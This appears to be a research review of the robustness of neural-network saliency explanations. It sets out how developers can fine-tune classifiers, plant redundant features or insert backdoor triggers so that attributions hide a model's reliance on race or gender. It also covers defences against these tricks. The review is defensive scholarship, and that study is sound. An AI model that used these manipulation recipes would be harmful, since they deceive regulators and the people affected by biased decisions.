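The combined loss takes the least time to train of the methods with complete timings. ATEX has a lower figure, but it covers only the last of the method's three steps, so it isn't comparable. Memory use follows a similar order. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the combined loss uses 2.65 times as much memory as plain training, the Hessian penalty 6.62 times and IGA 6.74 times.

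The saving made experiments on ImageNet-100 feasible. Joo and colleagues believe theirs was the first work to check the robustness of explanations on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10. But the method still multiplies training time by four or five, a serious burden for anyone training a large model, and the search over two penalty weights multiplies it again. Joo and colleagues list both as limitations.

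### Maps that are stable and useless

Joo and colleagues found that when the weight on the cosine term is too large, the saliency map highlights edges whatever the input. Random perturbation similarity is then very high, because a little noise hardly moves the edges in a picture, but insertion scores are low.

Joo et al. chose their settings by similarity, which can't measure quality on its own. Their limit on accuracy doesn't rule out bad settings, since a network can classify well and still have useless gradients. The chosen networks have higher insertion scores than plain training, so their gradients had not become useless. Anyone who applies the method to new data would also need to check the insertion score, or at least look at the maps.

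### Random noise against a real attacker

The training noise is random, whereas an attacker picks the worst direction, and in high dimensions this makes a large difference. Suppose the gradient turns sharply along one direction and hardly at all along the others. In $d$ dimensions, a random step typically has only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in that direction, and for a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. An attacker who steps along it therefore changes the gradient about 55 times as much as random noise of the same length, and training on random noise would barely penalize the gradient's sensitivity there.

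This may explain why the gain in similarity shrinks less than the gain in adversarial insertion between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. With the same network, the gain in similarity on ImageNet-100 is about three quarters of that on CIFAR-10 (0.152 against 0.207), while the gain in adversarial insertion is about two fifths (7.2 points against 17.2). ImageNet images usually have far more pixels, so random noise covers a smaller share of the possible directions. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the datasets differ in other ways too.

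The main results also rest on one attack with one target. Joo and colleagues report the same tendency at other perturbation sizes. But the attack ran for only 100 steps, and a longer search or a different target might do more damage. The method does not guarantee otherwise.

The main comparison leaves out SmoothGrad, an older and obvious alternative that averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Joo and colleagues checked that it withstands the attack, because its noise is much larger than the attacker's change. SmoothGrad needs no retraining, but every map requires computing many gradients. It may well be the better choice for someone who needs only a few maps from an existing classifier.

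No independent group appears to have re-tested the method. Joo and colleagues' published code would make a partial re-test fairly easy. It covers plain training, the Hessian penalty and the combined loss on both datasets, but not ATEX or IGA. Anyone repeating the experiments has to change the code's default activation, which is ReLU, and its default $\beta$, which is 20.

### Doubts about the measures

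In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) later argued that the field's usual robustness measures are too strict. Because these measures compare maps pixel by pixel, a shift of one or two pixels counts as a large change even when the map still highlights the same object, and random noise can look as harmful as a deliberate attack. They propose counting a top-ranked pixel as preserved if it lands close to another top-ranked pixel. After an attack on integrated gradients on two simple datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the overlap was about 40% under the strict count and above 90% with a tolerance of one pixel.

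Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a perturbation, and about 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure. That figure is generous because it includes answers from people who found the two maps different but thought both related to the image.

Random perturbation similarity uses cosine similarity, which also compares maps pixel by pixel, so the same objection applies to it. A version that tolerated small shifts would probably raise the score of plain training and narrow the gap to the combined loss. The objection applies less to adversarial insertion, because a ranking shifted by one pixel still restores nearly the same part of the picture.

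Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarial training made attributions more robust on small datasets but not on larger ones. With random noise on ImageNet, the overlap of top-ranked pixels for Gradient was 0.38 in an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.17 in an adversarially trained one. Local gradient alignment did keep some of its benefit on ImageNet-100, though that dataset has only a tenth of ImageNet's classes.

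Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that two images may look alike to a person and still get quite different scores from the network, in which case the explanation ought to change. In one of their examples, a network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel was added, and 85% with noise of 0.06. Random perturbation similarity uses noise of about 0.06 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and its definition doesn't require the prediction to stay the same. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from more stable predictions. This objection is more serious for someone ranking attribution methods than for Joo and colleagues, who want a better network and hold the attribution method fixed.

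In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made their maps steadier under input noise but less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training partly repaired this. When 65 graduate students rated maps on a five-point scale, average trust was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring added. But both treatments lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten points, while the combined loss lowered it by one. Joo and colleagues have no comparable evidence on whether people find their maps more useful.

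### A cheaper rival

The strongest reason to doubt that the method is worth the effort comes from Mehrpanah and colleagues, whose theory links large learning rates to low input curvature. Their sensitivity measure, like the cosine criterion, depends only on the attribution's direction. An attacker searches for the small perturbation that moves the attribution furthest, with both attributions rescaled to length 1 and a penalty for changing the network's output. The measure is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses completely.

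They trained ResNet50 on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 77 | 0.61 ± 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 ± 0.3 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84 | 0.11 ± 0.3 |
| Softplus throughout | 75 | 0.10 ± 0.2 |
| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 ± 0.2 |

The large learning rate matches the explicit penalty with about a quarter of the compute. The spreads are wide, so the small differences at the bottom of the table are not meaningful, but the gap from the untreated network is large. The penalty acts only on the gradient's length, yet the direction became much more stable. This agrees with how well the ℓ2 term did on its own in 2023.

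Another treatment, which swapped the activation function after training, also reached a sensitivity of 0.00. But accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance with ten classes, so its explanations, like the edge maps, were stable but explained nothing useful.

Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test local gradient alignment, so their results don't show which approach is better. The 2023 networks already used Softplus and still had much room for improvement, at least under random noise. But because training with the combined loss takes four times as long, it should now have to beat an ordinary network trained with a larger learning rate.

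Neither approach clearly extends to attention-based attributions. Transformers, which underlie most current language models and many image models, weigh parts of their input against each other, and researchers often use these attention weights as explanations. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training methods that stabilize gradients often fail to stabilize attention weights and can make them more fragile. The softmax makes the weights in each layer sum to one, and a large learning rate lets them concentrate on a few parts of the image, where a small perturbation can shift them substantially. Joo and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and attributions close to the input gradient.

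## Whether the defence answers the 2019 result on fooling by fine-tuning

Three of the 2023 paper's five authors, Heo, Joo and Moon, had already found another way to falsify explanations. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), they fine-tuned the network until its attributions were false, without changing the images.

Heo and colleagues imagine a company that needs a regulator's approval for a model that predicts people's incomes. The regulator can check accuracy on held-out data, but has to look at attributions to see whether the model relies on race or sex. A lazy developer finds that it does, and fine-tunes the model to hide the bias from the attributions instead of fixing it. Heo and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, which records people's personal details and whether their income is high or low. LRP gave race and sex high importance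 in the original network but not in the fine-tuned one, and accuracy stayed essentially the same.

### The fooling loss

Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights $w_0$ and minimises

$$L_C(\mathcal{D}; w) + \lambda\, L_F(\mathcal{D}_{fool}; w, w_0).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the training set $\mathcal{D}$, which preserves accuracy. The second penalises differences between the attributions on the images in $\mathcal{D}_{fool}$ and what the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The 2023 defence also adds a term that depends on the attribution and differentiates it with respect to the model's weights.

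Passive fooling makes the maps uninformative. Location fooling pulls every map towards one fixed mask, such as the frame of the image. Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map, and centre-mass fooling pushes the map's centre of mass away from its original position.

Active fooling makes the maps point to the wrong object. Heo and colleagues built composite images that each contained an African elephant and a fire engine. They then trained the network so that the map for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine, and vice versa.

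Heo and colleagues attacked three large pre-trained ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, through two attribution methods, LRP and Grad-CAM. They computed LRP at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by their gradients, into a coarse saliency map. The table gives the percentage of images on which the fooling succeeded, by thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose. Active fooling has two figures, one for the elephant and one for the fire engine.

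| Fooling | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Centre-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Active | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

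Passive fooling worked in almost every case. Active fooling depended heavily on the network and failed on DenseNet121, although some of that network's maps changed visibly without reaching the threshold.

The fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, fell by about 2 percentage points. Top-5 accuracy, which counts any of the first five guesses, fell by about 1 point. The largest top-1 loss was 3.1 points, for location fooling of LRP on ResNet50. Because the attack changes the weights, it works on images the developer has never seen, whereas input manipulation has to be repeated for every image.

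### Whether the network's reasoning changed too

If fine-tuning had changed what the network relies on, the new maps might be accurate. To check, Heo and colleagues perturbed pixels in the order a map ranked them and measured how much the prediction worsened. They tested DenseNet121 after top-k fooling of Grad-CAM. Following the original map's ranking worsened the predictions of the original and fine-tuned networks by about the same amount, so both seem to rely on much the same pixels. Following the manipulated map's ranking worsened predictions less than perturbing pixels in random order.

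Heo and colleagues write that a regulator who sees only the manipulated model cannot detect the bias, but their own test might serve as a partial check. The regulator could run the test on the submitted model, without the original model or its training data, and find that the map ranks pixels worse than chance. This would catch the crude maps in these experiments, though perhaps not a more plausible false map.

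They also tested whether adversarial training or SmoothGrad would hinder the manipulation. An adversarially trained ResNet50 was no harder to manipulate. Location fooling of Grad-CAM succeeded while adversarial training continued, and the model stayed accurate on both clean and attacked images. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and producing convincingly false SmoothGrad maps on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 points. They end the paper by calling for explanation methods that can withstand model manipulation.

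### Different attackers

Joo and colleagues did not take up that call in 2023. They cite the 2019 attack in one sentence of their related work section, alongside three other papers on attacks that alter model parameters. They define the attack they defend against as a change to the input, and all their robustness tests use altered inputs.

In the 2023 setting, the developer is honest, and an outsider alters an image after the model is in use. In the 2019 setting, the developer is the attacker and alters the weights before anyone else sees the model. Because the 2023 defence is a training method, that attacker decides whether to apply it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, likewise lists separate remedies. It recommends attributions that change little between neighbouring inputs to deal with altered inputs, and querying the model only on realistic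 data to deal with models trained to deceive explanation methods.

Both attacks are possible because a model's accuracy does not fully determine its gradient. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with two decision boundaries that classify the same data almost equally well but have very different gradients. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, assuming that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Training fixes the scores on this surface, and therefore the gradient along it, but not the gradient perpendicular to it.

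For any classifier and any choice of target maps, the theorem gives a second classifier that has identical scores on all the data and whose gradients match the targets with a mean squared error of at most $k/d$, where $k$ is the dimension of the surface and $d$ is the dimension of the input. The proof first rescales the gradients and targets so that no entry exceeds 0.5. In practice, Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose maps showed the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

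### Why aligned gradients can still mislead

The 2023 penalty removes some of this freedom by making gradients at neighbouring points similar, but similar gradients can all be misleading. Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 paper makes this argument, but an example with two features is enough to show it.

Suppose two features are equal in every record, $x_1 = x_2$. A linear model with weights (1, 0) uses $x_1$ as its score, and one with weights (0, 1) uses $x_2$. Both models give every record the same score, so their cross-entropy is the same. Their gradients are constant, so the cosine criterion, the ℓ2 criterion and the Hessian are zero for both. The training noise makes the two features differ, but the loss uses the noisy points only to compare gradients. The 2023 loss therefore has the same value for both models, even though one model's attribution is entirely to the first feature and the other's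 is entirely to the second.

If $x_1$ is a protected attribute and $x_2$ an innocent-looking stand-in, the developer can submit the second model without losing accuracy. Its attribution is strictly correct, because the model never uses $x_1$, but it gives every person the same output as the first model.

Anders and colleagues give a starker example, in which the model still uses the protected attribute. A bank scores applicants by gender and income with weights 0.9 and 0.1, then adds the tax they paid as a third feature with weight zero. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so the bank can add $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$ without changing anyone's score. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax. Gender affects decisions as much as before, but its attribution now looks negligible. This model is linear too, so its gradients are perfectly aligned.

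For images, location fooling trains a network to produce nearly the same map every time, and a map that always highlights the frame is perfectly stable. Joo and colleagues got edge maps when the cosine penalty was too strong, which shows that a network can satisfy the penalty with an uninformative map. A dishonest developer could even leave the penalty on during the fooling, as Heo and colleagues did with adversarial training. The result might be a false explanation that nobody can change by altering the input. This might also make SmoothGrad less effective, because averaging over noisy copies helps little if the gradient is equally false at all of them.

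Smoother networks may still be harder to fool, or may lose more accuracy in the process. Testing this would require running the 2019 attack on the 2023 networks, with and without the penalty, and neither paper reports doing so.

The closest evidence comes from Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*. They studied backdoors, in which an attacker fine-tunes a network to behave normally until a small trigger pattern in the image changes the explanation, the prediction or both. Training with Softplus at $\beta = 5$, one part of the 2023 defence, gave little protection. For Grad-CAM and a related method, Relevance-CAM, the median rank correlation between the original and attacked maps stayed below 0.3. They cited the alignment penalty but did not test it.

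The defence still helps in the setting it was built for, such as when a lender trains its own model honestly and worries about applicants altering their data. But anyone who later gets access to the weights can fine-tune away the protection that the penalty provides.

### Certified limits on what changed weights can do

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022), published at ICLR 2023, was the direct attempt to cover altered weights. Heo and Weller co-wrote both this paper and the alignment paper. Wicker and colleagues compute a guaranteed limit on how much any attack within a set range can change the explanation, rather than testing particular attacks.

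The method assigns an interval to every number an attacker might change. Each input feature may move by up to $\epsilon$, and each weight $W$ may lie between $W - \gamma|W|$ and $W + \gamma|W|$. The method then carries lower and upper bounds through every layer to the output and back through the gradient computation to the input, which gives an interval for every entry of the input gradient. This takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes.

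For example, a score that multiplies one input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3 has a gradient of 6. If each weight can change by 2.5%, the first lies between 1.95 and 2.05 and the second between 2.925 and 3.075, so the gradient lies between 5.70 and 6.30.

To rule out a targeted attack, Wicker and colleagues find the point within these intervals that is closest to the attacker's target map. If that point is too far away to count as a success, no attack in the range can work. For an untargeted attack, they check the point furthest from the original gradient.

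The bounds are always valid but often too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the method bounds $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although $x - x$ is always 0. These errors build up from layer to layer.

Wicker and colleagues therefore train networks to have narrow intervals, by minimising

$$L(f^\theta(x)) + \alpha \sum_i \delta_i,$$

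where $L$ is the usual loss, $\delta_i$ is the width of the interval for entry $i$ of the gradient, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. When all the widths are zero, the gradient is the same throughout the range. The alignment penalty samples one random neighbour per image, whereas this one covers every neighbour and, if $\gamma$ is above zero, every nearby set of weights.

They tested altered weights with a version of the 2019 attack that uses gradient steps to search for damaging weights within the intervals. The target maps put all the importance in a small square near a corner of the image. They trained with $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ at 0.01 and tested with both at 0.025, using two sets of 28-by-28-pixel medical images, one of skin conditions and one of chest X-rays. Only their own training method gave useful guarantees. An ordinary network for the X-rays withstood the actual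 attacks well, but the method could not certify it.

They also compared their training with a Hessian penalty and an ℓ2 penalty. The main text describes the ℓ2 penalty as penalising differences between gradients, but the formula in the appendix penalises the length of the gradient at a noisy point, so it isn't the ℓ2 criterion of Joo and colleagues. On Adult, networks trained with this ℓ2 penalty were vulnerable to attack. On the MNIST handwritten digits, every penalty gave some robustness against a weaker attack, and the ℓ2 penalty came second to their method for certified explanations. These comparisons mostly concern altered inputs, so they show little about how well the older penalties would work against altered weights, and none of the rival methods used a cosine penalty.

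With the guarantee, accuracy fell by 5% on the skin images, 3% on the X-rays and 20% on a third medical image set, of blood cells. The method can't yet certify networks as large as VGG16, a smaller relative of the VGG19 that Heo and colleagues attacked. It also doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, both of which ResNet50 uses.

The 2.5% limit on weight changes is more fundamental. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that there will always be a classifier outside this range that corrupts the gradient, and the 2019 developer has no reason to stay inside it. The guarantee also covers changes measured from the certified network, so if that network was already fooled, the certificate would only show that its false explanation is stable. The method is therefore more useful to an honest developer who fears that someone will later tamper slightly with the weights than to a regulator who distrusts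 the developer.

One of their experiments is relevant to hidden bias. They corrupted the training labels in Adult and in German Credit, a dataset of credit ratings, to favour the majority group, then measured the sensitive feature's share of the total gradient. Their certified training revealed the bias more clearly than the other methods did, but nobody in this experiment was trying to hide it.

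### Defences against a dishonest developer

The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still ranks deliberate manipulation among the field's most significant findings. Each defence so far covers part of the problem.

Anders and colleagues change the explanation instead of the network. They project the gradient onto the surface where the data lie, which removes the part that training did not constrain. With two equal features, the data lie along the diagonal, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) project to (0.5, 0.5). In the bank example, the original and manipulated weights both project to about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), and gender is again the most important feature. This corrects the weakness that the alignment penalty does not address. The projected maps were also much more robust when the attacker trained against them directly.

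The surface is hard to find. For simple images, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. For CIFAR-10 they had to train a separate network, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they describe ImageNet as resource-intensive and challenging. The regulator would also need representative data, which the company keeps to itself in the 2019 scenario.

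Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, check an explanation against the model's behaviour on real records. Their test, AXE, keeps only the features the explanation ranks highest and tries to recover the model's prediction from the most similar records. If the explanation is good, those features should be enough.

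They tested AXE on models built to deceive LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a prediction by querying the model on artificially altered inputs. These models discriminate on real records but not on the artificial ones. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten cases. On German Credit, for instance, the explanation that named the protected feature scored 1.00, against 0.68 for the false one. Two older measures, which alter features and track how the output changes, failed half the time. The pixel test suggested earlier may fail in the same way, because it also relies on altered inputs and a developer could train the model to pass it.

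AXE has its own limits. It would give two equal features the same score, because each predicts the output equally well. It also works on tables, where a single column can decide a prediction, and would need substantial changes for images, where a single pixel rarely does.

Kadir and colleagues then repaired backdoored networks. They found that much of the backdoor is in the learned scale and shift of the batch normalisation layers, so they dropped those parameters at test time and normalised with the statistics of the current batch. On CIFAR-10 images with the trigger, this lowered the error in Grad-CAM maps from 0.33 to 0.05, but also lowered accuracy from 89% to 85%. For plain Gradient, accuracy fell from 82% to 73%, and they concede that the maps did not improve as they had hoped. All the attacks they tested use a trigger, whereas the 2019 attack changes the explanation of every image.

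A developer could also cheat more simply, by using one model for predictions and another for explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with cryptography. The developer commits to its weights without revealing them, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each LIME explanation. The customer can use the proof to confirm that the developer computed the explanation correctly from those weights. For small networks, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about 90 seconds, and checking one took about 0.1 seconds.

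Yadav and colleagues say that this does not stop a company from committing to a model it has already trained to deceive. Preventing that would take a proof of the training itself, which could show that the developer used an agreed loss, perhaps including the alignment penalty, with no fooling term. The proof would also have to cover the starting weights. In the bank example, every update from the cross-entropy is a combination of applicants' records, all of which satisfy the tax rule, so gradient descent never changes the redundant component. The bank could therefore plant that component before training, and it would survive unless weight decay removed it.
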